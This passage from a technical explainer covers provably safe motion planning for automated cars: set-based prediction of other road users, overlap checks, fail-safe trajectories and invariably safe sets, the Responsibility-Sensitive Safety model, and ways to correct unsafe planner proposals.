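| Car, 11.5 m/s² (Wang and Althoff) | 0.92 m | 5.75 m | 23 m |
| Car, 8 m/s² (Koschi and Althoff) | 0.64 m | 4 m | 16 m |
| Cyclist, 3.5 m/s² (Koschi and Althoff) | 0.28 m | 1.75 m | 7 m |
| Pedestrian, 1 m/s² (Koschi and Althoff) | 0.08 m | 0.5 m | 2 m |

A car 1.8 meters wide in the middle of a 3.5-meter lane has 0.85 meters of space on each side. With the larger bound, it could cross the lane marking within 0.4 seconds. After two seconds, the circle is 46 meters across and covers the width of a typical highway. If this bound were the only restriction, the ego vehicle could hardly ever pass another car.

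The lane-following abstraction removes most of this area. It ignores the limit on sideways acceleration and allows the vehicle to be anywhere across its permitted lanes, but it limits how far along the road the vehicle can get. The vehicle may not reverse, leave the road or drive in lanes for oncoming traffic, and its speed may not exceed a set multiple of the speed limit, 1.2 in both studies. Because engine power is limited, the model also caps forward acceleration at a_max·v_S/v when the vehicle's speed v is above a certain speed v_S.

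Wang and Althoff set v_S to 5 m/s, so a car traveling at a highway speed of 30 m/s can accelerate at no more than 11.5 × 5/30 = 1.9 m/s². In two seconds, it can get only 3.7 meters farther than it would at constant speed, compared with 23 meters in the acceleration-bounded model. The lane-following abstraction of Koschi and Althoff places no limit on braking, so the rear edge of the area still comes from the acceleration-bounded model. Combining the two models narrows the car's possible position after two seconds from 37 to 83 meters beyond its starting point to between 37 and 64 meters.

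The safe-distance abstraction represents the rule that drivers must not follow too closely or cut in. Vehicles that are behind the ego vehicle or could merge into its lane must keep free an area of that lane that starts at the ego vehicle's rear bumper and extends some way ahead of it. The rule doesn't apply to a vehicle already ahead, because the ego vehicle is responsible for that distance. Without this rule, the prediction would allow a car in the next lane to swerve directly in front of the ego vehicle and brake. Koschi and Althoff found in their recordings from public roads that the rule left the ego vehicle enough free space even on roads with several lanes.

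The predicted occupancy is the area that all three abstractions permit:

O = O_acc ∩ O_lane ∩ (O_safe)ᶜ,

where O_acc and O_lane are the occupancies from the acceleration-bounded and lane-following abstractions, and (O_safe)ᶜ is everything outside the area that the vehicle must keep free.

Intersecting the sets removes only positions that the other car cannot reach without breaking a restriction. A car that obeys all the restrictions also obeys those of each abstraction, so its position lies in every set and therefore in their intersection.

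The predicted area can also include points that no real car can reach. In one model, a car might reach a point near the front left corner by steering hard left, and in another, by accelerating fully. A real car would have to do both at once, and its tires do not have enough grip for that. Neither model excludes the point, so the intersection of their predictions is still an over-approximation.

The program subtracts O_safe from the prediction, so if O_safe were too large, it would remove places where another vehicle may legally be. While the other sets err on the large side, Koschi and Althoff therefore make this one deliberately too small. They also allow for a vehicle that overtakes, merges at a legal distance and then brakes as hard as it can.

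### Getting the rules and limits right

Koschi and Althoff add further abstractions for turning circles and right of way. The proof holds without any of these additions. If engineers leave out a traffic rule, the predicted areas grow, and the ego vehicle has to drive more cautiously. Althoff and Magdici call their approach inherently safe in this respect. Engineers can therefore start with a few rules and add others country by country.

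The prediction is unsafe if it excludes something that a driver can legally do. Althoff and Dolan measured progress along the center of the lane and noted that their method did not yet account for drivers who cut corners. On a right-angle turn in a 3.5-meter lane, the inner edge is 2.7 meters shorter than the center line, so a driver who follows it could get ahead of the predicted area. Althoff and Magdici corrected this by measuring along the inner edge. Where a left bend turns into a right bend, their path jumps straight to the other edge of the lane. No car could do this, but the jump guarantees that no real route is shorter than the path.

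Applying a rule to a finished prediction can also leave the predicted area larger than necessary. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) considers a road with a no-passing sign. It first computes everywhere the other car could go, then removes what breaks the rule. Cutting the forbidden places out of the area at each moment can leave places that the car could have reached only by passing illegally a moment earlier. The paper's method instead encloses the set of legal behaviors, which removes those places too.

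The numerical limits also depend on judgment. Althoff and Magdici used a maximum acceleration of 10 m/s², based on the friction between tires and road. A prediction with Koschi and Althoff's default of 8 m/s² therefore leaves out the hardest braking that good tires allow. The larger value covers more behavior but marks more of the road as possibly occupied.

Althoff and Magdici used recordings of a 0.6-kilometer section of US Highway 101 in Los Angeles to test whether their limits were wide enough. They predicted two seconds ahead for 1,074 vehicles, and none left its predicted area. This supports the model for ordinary driving, but the recordings cover only 45 minutes of the morning rush on one highway and contain few extreme maneuvers.

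To test whether the predicted areas were needlessly large, researchers simulated a detailed car with suspension, individual wheels and realistic tires, and searched for the most varied motions it could perform at a fork in the road. In each time interval, the simulated car could get close to the border of the predicted area. The prediction therefore included little road that a car could not reach, although most drivers would use only part of it.

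Predicting only the worst maneuver, such as full braking by the car ahead, can miss other maneuvers. Wang and Althoff compared such a prediction with the set-based one in an example from highway traffic. Both were safe for 0.4 seconds, but after one second a car had changed lanes, which only the set-based prediction included. Sideways motion also has no single worst maneuver. Althoff and Dolan showed that a car steering fully to the left reaches the edge of the possible area at some times, while a car that combines steering with braking reaches it at others.

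### The area the ego vehicle will cover

The safety layer has the ego vehicle's plan, so it can predict that vehicle's motion with much less uncertainty than the motion of other road users. But the vehicle will not follow the plan exactly, because its position measurements are slightly off, wind and potholes push it sideways, and the controller takes time to correct its course.

Althoff and Dolan calculate how large these deviations can become. They describe the car by seven variables, including its speed, heading and front wheel angle, and combine its equations of motion with those of the controller. The program then computes every state the car could reach while it tries to follow the proposed trajectory, for all sensor errors and disturbances within given bounds. The deviations depend on the controller, so engineers who replace it must also replace the controller's equations in the check.

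The program converts the result into a rectangle for each short time interval, aligned with the planned direction of travel. Its width is

w = w_s + w_v + w_Ψ,

where w_s is the width of the area in which the car's center could be, w_v is the width of the car, and w_Ψ is an allowance for an inexact heading. The length has the same three parts. The allowance for heading is easy to overlook, but a car 4.5 meters long and 1.8 meters wide takes up 16 centimeters more width if it points two degrees away from its planned direction.

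Althoff and Dolan argue against the simpler method of adding the same margin around every trajectory. A car can easily stray more than a meter from its plan in an aggressive evasive maneuver, so the margin would have to be at least that large. But a car creeping between two parked vehicles stays very close to its plan, and even a margin of less than a meter could make a safe gap appear too narrow. A margin calculated for each trajectory can be large for the evasive maneuver and small for the narrow gap.

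The researchers' test drives at a former steel production site in Pittsburgh illustrate why the model should include disturbances. An automated Cadillac drove the same planned trajectory, a double lane change, 14 times on a stretch with potholes and loose tarmac and 13 times on a better surface. The measured motions formed two distinct groups. The researchers chose the disturbance bounds for this site and left validating them with extensive test drives to future work.

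The bounds on sensor errors can also be exceeded. For position, Althoff and Dolan allowed an error of 6 centimeters in each direction, which covers 99.7% of readings if the errors follow a normal distribution. They state that, with bounds of this kind, the check guarantees safety only with a certain probability. Wider bounds increase this probability, but they also enlarge the ego vehicle's rectangle, so more proposals fail the check.

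### Testing for overlap

The planning horizon is divided into consecutive time intervals τ₁, τ₂ and so on. For each interval, the program combines all positions that a vehicle could occupy at any moment within it. The trajectory passes if

O_ego(τ_k) ∩ O_i(τ_k) = ∅

for every interval τ_k and every other road user i, where ∅ is the empty set. Wang and Althoff model the edges of the road as stationary obstacles, so the same test also rules out driving off the road.

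Comparing positions only at single instants, say every half second, would be simpler but could miss a collision. Suppose the ego vehicle drifts into the path of an oncoming car, and both are 4.5 meters long and travel at 25 m/s. They approach each other at 50 m/s, or 25 meters per half second. If their front bumpers are 8 meters apart at one instant, then by the next the cars have driven through each other and their rear bumpers are 8 meters apart, so neither comparison detects the collision.

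The test can find an overlap even when two vehicles would not collide, because it compares all the road each one covers during an interval. For example, two cars can cross the same spot within half a second, one after the other, without touching. Althoff and Magdici recommend starting with intervals of 0.5 seconds and halving any interval in which the areas overlap. The program then repeats the test on the two halves, so it uses shorter intervals only where vehicles come close.

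The shape of the areas is another compromise between precision and speed. Althoff and Magdici use polygons, which can follow the bends of a road and are quick to intersect. A polygon with six corners covers all the positions that the acceleration-bounded model allows during an interval. Four more corners would give a closer fit, but Althoff and Magdici remove them to save memory and computing time, which makes the polygon slightly larger.

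The overlap test does not depend on how the program obtained the predicted areas. *SanDRA*, for example, can also use other prediction methods, as long as the areas they predict contain every future state that matters for safety.

### Why "safe" is conclusive and "not verified" is not

Let A and B be the areas that the ego vehicle and another car could cover in some time interval. The program has only overestimates of these areas, A′ and B′, with A ⊆ A′ and B ⊆ B′. If A′ and B′ do not overlap, then A and B cannot overlap either. A verdict of "safe" is therefore sound, meaning that it is never wrong as long as the assumptions hold.

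If A′ and B′ overlap, the proposal might be dangerous, or it might be harmless but hard to prove safe. In the harmless case, the overlap lies entirely in the area that the simplifications added.

In one of Althoff and Dolan's tests, the planned double lane change took the ego vehicle around an obstacle and through the oncoming lane. The obstacle and the other vehicles were virtual, so that a failure could not cause a real crash. With an oncoming car 110 to 120 meters away, the maneuver passed. With the car 85 to 95 meters away, it failed, and an earlier verified plan would have stopped the ego vehicle behind the obstacle. The prediction included the possibility that the oncoming car would accelerate to 8.4 m/s, 20% above the speed limit. A real driver might have kept to the limit or slowed down, and there might have been plenty of room, but the check could not assume this.

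A proposed trajectory can also fail for reasons unrelated to traffic. Althoff and Dolan's program simplifies the car's equations of motion and assumes a bound on the resulting error. If the error exceeds that bound, the program stops and returns the trajectory as "unsafe". It could try again with a larger bound, but then the check's running time would be unpredictable.

In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff use coarse abstractions to check a trajectory quickly and cautiously, then refine the check for as long as time remains. A trajectory that fails the coarse check may therefore pass a finer one a few milliseconds later, even though neither the trajectory nor the traffic has changed.

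Because of this asymmetry, some of the proposals the checking program rejects are safe. Penalizing the planner for every rejection during training can therefore teach it to avoid these safe maneuvers as well as unsafe ones.

### A car ahead that may brake

Suppose the ego vehicle is traveling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) on a highway. Another car is 40 meters ahead in the same lane, measured bumper to bumper, traveling at 25 m/s. The planner proposes to hold 30 m/s for the next two seconds, perhaps in preparation for a lane change. No other vehicles are nearby.

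The car ahead may brake at up to 8 m/s². Full braking determines the rear edge of its predicted area, because accelerating or changing lanes would only give the ego vehicle more room. The safe-distance rule does not limit this braking, because the ego vehicle is responsible for keeping its distance from a car in front.

After t seconds, the ego vehicle has moved 30t meters forward and the other car at least 25t − ½·8·t² meters. The smallest possible gap is therefore

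40 + 25t − 4t² − 30t = 40 − 5t − 4t².

This comes to 31 meters after one second and 14 meters after two. The two cars cannot collide within the horizon as long as the driver ahead stays within the assumed limits.

The interval test takes longer to reach this conclusion. The program first treats the two seconds as a single interval, in which the ego vehicle's front bumper reaches up to 60 meters from its starting point and the other car's rear bumper starts at 40 meters. These areas overlap, so the program cuts the interval in half. In the first second, the ego vehicle gets no farther than 30 meters, and the other car's rear bumper is at 40 meters or beyond. In the next second, the ego vehicle gets no farther than 60 meters, and the other car's rear bumper is at 61 meters or beyond. Both halves pass, the second by one meter. Shorter intervals would bring this margin closer to the true minimum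 of 14 meters.

Measurement errors change little in this case. If each car's position could be off by 0.1 meters and its speed by 0.1 m/s, the gap after two seconds could be 0.6 meters smaller. The braking limit matters more. Raising it from 8 to 10 m/s² would make the smallest gap 10 meters, and raising it to 11.5 m/s² would make it 7 meters. The proposal passes in each case.

The check has proved that the ego vehicle can hold its speed for two seconds without a collision. This does not establish that the proposal is safe, because at the end of those two seconds the ego vehicle is still traveling at 30 m/s, while the car 14 meters ahead may have slowed to 9 m/s.

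## What keeps the car safe after the checked trajectory ends?

At the end of the two seconds in the highway example, the ego vehicle needs 30²/16 = 56 meters to stop when braking at 8 m/s². The slower car is 14 meters ahead and needs only 5 meters to stop, so the ego vehicle has 14 + 5 = 19 meters. The trajectory contains no collision, but if the driver ahead brakes fully, the ego vehicle can no longer stop in time.

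*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) illustrates the problem with a car approaching road works. The car plans two collision-free trajectories that both end at high speed. After the first, it can still avoid the road works, but after the second it is going too fast to avoid a crash. A longer horizon does not solve this, because a trajectory of any finite length can still end in a state where a crash is unavoidable.

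### States with no way out

An inevitable collision state is one from which the car will hit something whatever it does next. Formally, x is such a state at time t₀ if, for every series of inputs u,

occ(χ(t; x, u)) ∩ O(t) ≠ ∅ at some time t ≥ t₀,

where χ(t; x, u) is the state the car reaches at time t, occ is the area of road it covers in that state, and O(t) is the area that obstacles occupy. For example, a car that drives toward a traffic jam at 10 m/s needs 6.25 meters to stop at 8 m/s². If it has only 5 meters left and no room to steer around the jam, it is in an inevitable collision state.

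To prove that a collision is inevitable, a program has to rule out every possible motion. To prove that a state is safe, it needs to find only one way out. Pek and Althoff therefore work with the invariably safe set, which contains the states from which the car can remain collision-free for all future time:

S(t) = {x ∈ F(t) | χ(t′; x, Φ) ∈ F(t′) for all t′ > t}.

Here F(t) contains the states in which the car does not touch any predicted area at time t, and Φ is a control rule such as "brake to a standstill and stay there". A state outside S(t) does not necessarily lead to a collision, because the predicted areas include the worst that other drivers may do, and drivers usually do something milder.

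The exact set is hard to compute because the program has to account for the car's dynamics, everyone else's behavior and an infinite stretch of time, for every combination of position and speed. Pek makes the problem finite by working backward from a state known to be safe, in which the car is stopped behind another stopped vehicle. The car can stay there indefinitely because the Vienna Convention forbids drivers behind it from running into it. Every state from which the car can reach this one without a collision is also safe, so the program can step backward in fractions of a second until it reaches the present.

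This is still too slow to do during the drive, so Pek and Althoff use a smaller set that is quick to compute. Caution means overestimating where other road users could be but underestimating the set of safe states, so that every state in the smaller set really is safe. The smaller set contains the states in which the car keeps a safe distance, which leaves room to brake behind the vehicle ahead, or an evasive distance, which leaves room to swerve into a neighboring lane.

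### Room to brake

Suppose the car ahead is traveling at v_lead and brakes as hard as it can, at a_lead. It stops after v_lead²/(2a_lead) meters. The ego vehicle, traveling at v, takes δ seconds to react and covers vδ meters in that time. It then brakes at a and needs another v²/(2a) meters. It stops behind the other car if the initial gap is at least

d_safe = v²/(2a) − v_lead²/(2a_lead) + vδ.

If both cars brake equally hard, this rule becomes the formula that Krasowski and colleagues used for following distances on the highway. Pek notes that researchers have formalized the rule in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

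The derivation compares only the points where the cars stop, so it works only if the cars do not touch before then. They cannot touch earlier if the car ahead brakes at least as hard as the ego vehicle. Once both cars have the same speed, the car ahead is slower from then on, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The smallest gap is therefore either the initial or the final one.

The formula fails if the ego vehicle can brake harder than the car ahead. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s² without delay, while the car ahead travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². They stop after 56.25 and 50 meters, so the formula gives a safe gap of 6.25 meters. But after 2.5 seconds the ego vehicle has gained 12.5 meters on the other car, so a vehicle that started 6.25 meters behind would already have crashed. Pek and Althoff give another formula for this case, which correctly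 yields 12.5 meters. They don't need it because they assume that other vehicles can brake at least as hard as the ego vehicle.

### Room to swerve

To swerve, the car has to move sideways by a distance d_eva, about the width of a lane. At a sideways acceleration a_lat and with a steering delay δ_steer, this takes

t_eva = √(2·d_eva/a_lat) + δ_steer.

The ego vehicle keeps its speed during the swerve, so the evasive distance is v·t_eva minus the distance the car ahead covers while braking. With a lane width of 3.5 meters, a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s² and a delay of 0.3 seconds, a swerve takes 1.62 seconds. The next table compares the evasive and braking distances for a stationary obstacle, with braking at 8 m/s² after the same 0.3-second delay.

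| Speed | Safe distance | Evasive distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 9 m | 16 m |
| 20 m/s | 31 m | 32 m |
| 30 m/s | 65 m | 49 m |

Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, while the distance needed to swerve grows only in proportion to it. As a last resort, braking therefore usually remains possible longer than swerving in a city, while swerving remains possible longer on a highway.

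A swerve helps only if the other lane has room, because the method requires the ego vehicle to keep a safe distance in that lane throughout the swerve. If the car ahead may change lanes too, its predicted area extends equally far back in both lanes, so swerving does not help. In one of Pek and Althoff's test drives, the escape route was therefore the shoulder, on the opposite side from the lane the other car had come from.

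The smaller set leaves out some safe states because the last possible way to avoid a collision generally combines braking with steering, which neither distance accounts for. Pek estimated how much is left out in a single urban scenario by also computing a set that certainly contains every safe state. The borders of the two sets were at most 3.1 meters apart, less than the length of a car, at a speed of 13.9 m/s.

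In the same scenario, the ego vehicle had two 3.5-second trajectories for overtaking a car. One ended at 10.3 m/s, and the other ended 2.7 meters farther along at 11.1 m/s. Both were free of collisions and so passed the overlap test, but only the slower one ended in the invariably safe set. When Pek continued the simulation, the faster trajectory led to a crash with the next vehicle.

### The highway example, continued

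The proposal was to hold 30 m/s for two seconds behind a car that was 40 meters ahead at 25 m/s. Assume that both cars brake at 8 m/s² and that the ego vehicle takes 0.3 seconds to react. At the start, the safe distance is

56.3 − 39.1 + 9 = 26.2 meters,

so the gap of 40 meters is sufficient. After two seconds in which the car ahead has braked fully, the safe distance is

56.3 − 5.1 + 9 = 60.2 meters,

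and the gap is 14 meters. The proposal as a whole fails.

Comparing where the two cars would stop shows how much of the proposal is safe. If the car ahead brakes at once, its rear bumper stops 40 + 39.1 = 79.1 meters from where the ego vehicle's front bumper started. If the ego vehicle holds its speed for t seconds and then decides to brake, it stops after 30t + 9 + 56.3 meters, which is less than 79.1 meters if t is below 0.46 seconds. The ego vehicle can therefore execute the first 0.4 seconds of the proposal, provided it has a braking trajectory ready to follow them. In the worst case, it will stop 1.8 meters behind the other car.

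A free shoulder that the car ahead may not use would give the ego vehicle more time. With the swerve from the table above, it could wait until about 0.97 seconds.

The driver ahead will probably not brake, in which case the deadline moves later. Suppose the car ahead continues at 25 m/s and the ego vehicle replans several times a second. The safe distance stays at 26.2 meters, while the gap shrinks by 5 meters a second and takes 2.8 seconds to reach that distance. The ego vehicle could therefore drive the entire two-second proposal in successively verified pieces, even though the check rejected it as a whole.

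### Cutting a proposal at the last safe moment

This is the principle behind Pek and Althoff's method. The learned planner, or any other planner, proposes an intended trajectory, which may be safe only against the most likely behavior of other traffic. The program follows it from the start and looks for the time-to-react, the last moment at which the car is still in the invariably safe set:

t_TTR = sup{t ∈ [t₀, t_h] | x(t) ∈ S(t)},

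where t_h is the end of the planning horizon and sup stands for the largest such time. The program uses the smaller set in place of S(t), so the moment it finds may be earlier than the true one but never later.

The time-to-react can be much shorter than the time-to-collision. In the highway example, the time-to-collision is 40/5 = 8 seconds, which a system relying on that measure would treat as safe, but the ego vehicle may have to brake in less than half a second.

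The program replaces the proposal with a fail-safe trajectory from the time-to-react onward. This emergency motion avoids every predicted area and ends in an invariably safe state, usually a standstill. Pek also allows it to end in safe following, where a verified cruise control keeps the distance to the car ahead. The proposal counts as verified only if the program has found both the part before the time-to-react and the fail-safe trajectory after it, and the car may execute only verified trajectories.

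The car normally doesn't use the fail-safe part. While the car drives the first part, the planner makes a new proposal, which replaces the whole plan if it passes the check. Pek and Althoff could have attached the fail-safe part earlier, but they chose the latest possible point because designers usually want a safety system to intervene as late as it can.

### Planning the way out

The car may not execute any part of a proposal until the program has found a fail-safe trajectory for it, so this search must be fast and dependable. Pek and Althoff don't use machine learning in the search because the emergency planner must meet strict time limits and engineers must be able to audit it.

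Planning around obstacles is hard for optimization software. A car can pass a parked van on the left or the right, but the average of the two paths leads into the van. A solver that improves a path in small steps can get stuck on one side even if the other is better. In a convex problem, any mixture of two permitted solutions is also permitted. A solution that no small change can improve is then the best overall, and solvers can find it efficiently. Pek and Althoff turn emergency planning into two convex problems by choosing the type of maneuver in advance and planning the motion along the road before the motion across it.

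The longitudinal program sets how far along the lane the car will be at each moment. It keeps the car behind the nearest predicted area and within limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). It selects a gentle motion from those that meet these constraints. The car must also keep the safe distance at the end of the trajectory. That distance depends on the square of the speed, which this type of program cannot handle, so Pek and Althoff approximate the curve of distance against speed with short straight lines. The lines lie slightly above the curve, so they slightly overestimate the safe distance.

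The lateral program takes the speeds from the longitudinal one and determines the steering. It represents the car by three overlapping circles and computes how far each could move to the left or right at each moment without touching a predicted area. It also applies the shared grip limit for braking and steering, which restricts the curvature of the path to

√(a_max² − a²)/v²,

where a is the acceleration or braking already planned and a_max is the total grip.

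The procedure tries braking alone first because passengers tend to prefer it. If braking is not enough, the procedure calculates the sideways acceleration needed to swerve and reserves grip for it. For example, moving 3.5 meters sideways within 1.5 seconds, including a 0.3-second delay, takes 2·3.5/1.2² = 4.9 m/s². If the tires can provide 8 m/s² in total, 6.4 m/s² remains for braking.

Because the motion is split in two, the lateral program has to work with speeds that are already fixed. Where steering and braking depend closely on each other, it may find no solution for those speeds, even though a different combination would have worked. The proposal then fails, and the car keeps its current plan.

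Pek reduces such failures by first computing which parts of the road the car could reach and grouping them into corridors. In one example, the car is standing still, a pedestrian is about to cross in front of it, and an obstacle blocks the lane to the left. The method finds one corridor in which the car waits for the pedestrian and another in which it passes her on the left and returns to its lane before reaching the obstacle.

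### Why the car always has a plan

Pek and Althoff prove by induction that the car stays safe for as long as it drives. They show that the car is safe at the start and that, if it is safe in one planning cycle, it is also safe in the next.

The car starts at a standstill in a place where it is allowed to stay, and its first fail-safe trajectory is to remain there. If the program can verify the first proposal, the car may set off, and otherwise it does not move.

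Suppose the car is executing a verified plan when the planner proposes a new one. If the program verifies the new plan, the car switches to it, and it too comes with a fail-safe trajectory. Otherwise, the car continues with the old plan, including the fail-safe trajectory at its end. In both cases, the car has a verified plan for the next cycle.

The safety argument doesn't depend on the quality of the planner's proposals. If a proposal fails the check, or the planner proposes nothing, the car brakes to a standstill along the last verified plan. Pek stores that plan in a separate, redundant memory so that the car can still follow it if the computer running the safety layer fails. The car returns to normal driving as soon as a new proposal passes, as it did in Koschi and Althoff's parking lot test.

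### What each step of the proof assumes

The starting step assumes the car begins in an invariably safe state. A parked car is in such a state as long as others obey the rule against running into it. When a system takes over from a human driver at 120 km/h, the car may not be in one, because the driver may be following too closely. The system would need to verify a first plan before taking control.

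When the program accepts a new proposal, the proof relies on the information available at that moment. The sensors must have detected every relevant road user within the assumed measurement errors, and the prediction must include everything that these road users may do. The result must also arrive before the new plan is due to begin. Pek's program discards late results, so a slow computer can make the car miss a proposal without making it less safe.

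When the program rejects a proposal, the car follows a plan from an earlier cycle, perhaps for several seconds. The proof that this plan is safe relies on an older prediction, and it holds only if everyone has stayed within the limits assumed at the time. The brakes and tires must also perform as assumed. If the road turns out to be icy, the car will not stop where it should.

The proof's last assumption is that the car is safe forever once it has stopped, because drivers behind it must not cause a rear-end collision. On a highway at night, a stopped car can still be hit, so this assumption is more about who would be at fault than about how dangerous stopping is.

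The rejection step is the most vulnerable to a wrong assumption about other traffic, as the highway example shows. The ego vehicle has executed 0.4 seconds of the proposal and has a plan to stop after 77.3 meters. If the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, it stops after 71.3 meters, and the ego vehicle would hit it by following the stored plan. The ego vehicle might still avoid the crash by braking harder than planned, but the proof no longer guarantees this.

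A broken traffic rule has a similar effect. Once the prediction stops assuming that the rule is followed, the predicted areas grow and the safe set shrinks. The car may then be outside the safe set, with a stored plan that relied on the rule. In that case, the induction has to start again from the next plan that the program can verify.

### Distance rules instead of trajectories

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes another way to let any planner drive safely, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The paper comes from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. RSS leaves the planner free while the car keeps certain distances, and prescribes a response when the car no longer keeps them.

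RSS interprets the legal duty to take reasonable care through five rules, such as "Do not hit someone from behind" and "Right-of-way is given, not taken". The paper argues that absolute safety is impossible, since a car surrounded by others cannot prevent them from crashing into it. RSS is therefore meant to ensure that the automated car never causes an accident, which is close to legal safety.

The safe distance to a car ahead is

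d_min = vρ + ½·a_accel·ρ² + (v + a_accel·ρ)²/(2a_min) − v_lead²/(2a_max),

or zero if this is negative. Here ρ is the response time, a_accel is the most the ego vehicle may accelerate during that time, a_min is the least it must brake afterward, and a_max is the hardest braking expected of the car ahead. If a_accel is zero, this is the same formula as Pek and Althoff's.

A similar formula gives a safe distance to the side. A situation is dangerous only if both distances are too short, because cars can safely drive side by side in neighboring lanes or follow each other in the same lane. The required response depends on which distance became too short last. If it was the distance along the road, the car behind has to brake. If it was the distance to the side, both cars have to stop moving toward each other. The ego vehicle works out its response to each road user separately and obeys the strictest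 limit, which keeps the computation small.

In the highway example, the two methods give similar results. With a response time of 0.3 seconds, an allowed acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking at 8 m/s² for both cars, RSS would classify the situation as dangerous after 0.38 seconds if the car ahead brakes fully, and the ego vehicle would then have 0.3 seconds to start braking. Pek and Althoff's method allows 0.46 seconds before the same reaction time begins, because it does not include acceleration by the ego vehicle during that time.

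The methods differ more when the other road user is also expected to respond. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a pedestrian standing on a residential street. Assuming a response time of half a second and an acceleration of 2 m/s², they calculate that cars must be able to stay outside a circle with a radius of 50 centimeters around her. The circle is so small because under RSS she is expected to stop after the half second. Set-based prediction includes the possibility that she keeps going, so with Koschi and Althoff's default acceleration limit of 1 m/s², the reserved radius reaches 2 meters after two seconds and continues to grow.

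RSS therefore blocks less of the road. It also includes right-of-way rules, which Krasowski and colleagues' intersection check lacked. A car on the priority road may drive normally as long as the other car can still stop before the junction.

Like Pek and Althoff, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use induction. Their proof divides time into intervals that each end in a non-dangerous situation, and shows that no collision can happen within an interval if the cars respond as prescribed. They state that the proof fails if the car ahead brakes harder than a_max. Setting a_max extremely high would avoid this, but the ego vehicle would then have to treat every moving car ahead as if it were stationary. They want regulators to choose a_max.

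### The dispute over RSS

Pek and Althoff argue that RSS cannot give strong guarantees because it assumes that other people follow common-sense rules, and they may not. They also argue that RSS lacks a formal specification, which makes it hard to verify a trajectory while the car is driving.

The first criticism applies in part to their own method, which also guarantees safety only if other road users obey traffic rules. When one car follows another in a single lane, RSS assumes no more than their method does, which is that the car ahead will not reverse or brake too hard. But when two cars drift toward each other, or a pedestrian steps into the road, the RSS proof requires both sides to respond correctly. Set-based prediction does not require this, although it assumes that other road users will not make some illegal moves, such as cutting in too closely.

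RSS requires the ego vehicle to avoid an accident when another driver fails to respond, if it can do so without causing a different one. The ego vehicle plans this evasion by assuming that the other car will keep its current acceleration, or stop if it is braking. This is a single predicted motion, so a driver who first swerves and then brakes could make the evasion fail. Pek and Althoff's method would drop the rule that the driver broke and consider every motion that the remaining limits allow. This is more careful, but it may leave the car without any plan that passes.

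Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not appear to have replied to Pek and Althoff directly. In general statements about RSS, Mobileye says that the model accounts for the worst case within stated assumptions and guarantees that the automated car will never cause an accident. Mobileye has also invited outsiders to name a scenario that a car operating under RSS could not handle. It denies that the model is designed to avoid liability, a suspicion people could just as easily have about legal safety.

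The model has changed since its first presentation. In October 2017, Engadget's *Intel proposes a mathematical formula for self-driving car safety* described it in terms of a "default emergency policy", the most aggressive evasive action the car may take to remain in a safe state or return to one. This policy resembles a fail-safe trajectory, but the revised paper bases the model on safe distances and prescribed responses instead.

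The second criticism was fair when Pek and Althoff made it. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) also notes that the RSS rules lack a logical formalization, so nobody can derive their consequences by logic. It proposes a formalization based on obligations and permissions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later expressed RSS in the language of KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that Prebet and colleagues used for their single-lane shield, and proved that cars following the model do not collide. Its method also translates the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, and derives monitors that measure whether a simulated car stays within the model.

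For car following, this answers much of the criticism, but the proof covers only motion along the road. A learned planner that may propose any trajectory will also propose sideways motions, for which the formal case for RSS is weaker.

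## How can an unsafe proposal be corrected without going back to a fixed list?

If the highest-ranked maneuver on a fixed list fails the safety check, the safety layer can try the next one. A planner that proposes trajectories doesn't provide such a list, but a program can search for a similar trajectory that passes. For example, a lane change that ends 2 meters too close to the car ahead might pass with slightly more braking.

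*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) divides the available methods into action replacement, action projection and action masking. Replacement discards a proposal that fails verification and executes a safe motion instead. Projection executes the safe motion closest to the proposal. Masking computes the safe motions first and lets the planner choose only among those. All three give the same guarantee, because the car executes only verified motions. They differ in how much computation they need and in what the planner can learn.

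### Replacing the proposal

Replacing an unsafe proposal requires only a yes-or-no safety check and one safe alternative, such as a fail-safe trajectory. Pek and Althoff's method replaces only part of the proposal, since the car still follows it up to the time-to-react. If the program knows the whole set of safe actions, it can also pick a replacement from that set at random. The survey by Krasowski and colleagues describes a variant by Shao and colleagues that tries several random actions near the failed one and executes the closest one that passes the check. If none passes, it executes a fail-safe action.

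Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, tested replacing unsafe actions with a fallback maneuver on a small simulated wheeled robot. In one task the robot had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall, and in another it had to circle quickly inside a wall. Before each action, a filter simulated that action followed by the fallback. The robot took the action only if the simulation ended in a safe stop, and otherwise it executed the fallback. In five training runs per task, the robot never touched an obstacle, and it eventually earned at least as much reward as robots trained without a filter. But the pillars and walls did not move as other road users do, so the test left out the main difficulty of traffic.

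Replacing an unsafe proposal ignores how close it came to passing. A trajectory that falls 10 centimeters short of the safe distance leads to the same emergency plan as one that steers into a barrier.

### Finding the nearest safe motion

Action projection solves the problem

minimize dist(a, â) subject to φ(s, â) = 1,

where a is the proposal, â is the motion the car will execute, s is the current state, and φ equals 1 for motions that pass the check. If the proposal passes, the nearest safe motion is the proposal itself, and the car executes it unchanged. A single calculation therefore does both the checking and the correcting. It requires a meaningful distance between actions, which exists for two accelerations but not for "change left" and "stay in lane".

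In the highway example, the planner proposed to hold 30 m/s for two seconds behind a slower car. If the program may change this proposal only by adding constant braking, it would need to brake at 5.3 m/s² or more. With that minimum braking, the ego vehicle would be traveling at 19.5 m/s after two seconds with a gap of 24.5 meters, which is exactly the safe distance if the car ahead has braked fully.

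Pek and Althoff's method would let the ego vehicle hold its speed for the first 0.4 seconds, with hard braking as a fallback. But projection changes the motion from the start, because it counts a small change over the whole trajectory as closer to the proposal than a large change near the end. A planner can avoid this early change by proposing to hold 30 m/s for 0.4 seconds and then brake at 8 m/s². That trajectory passes unchanged, and the planner can replace it before the braking begins.

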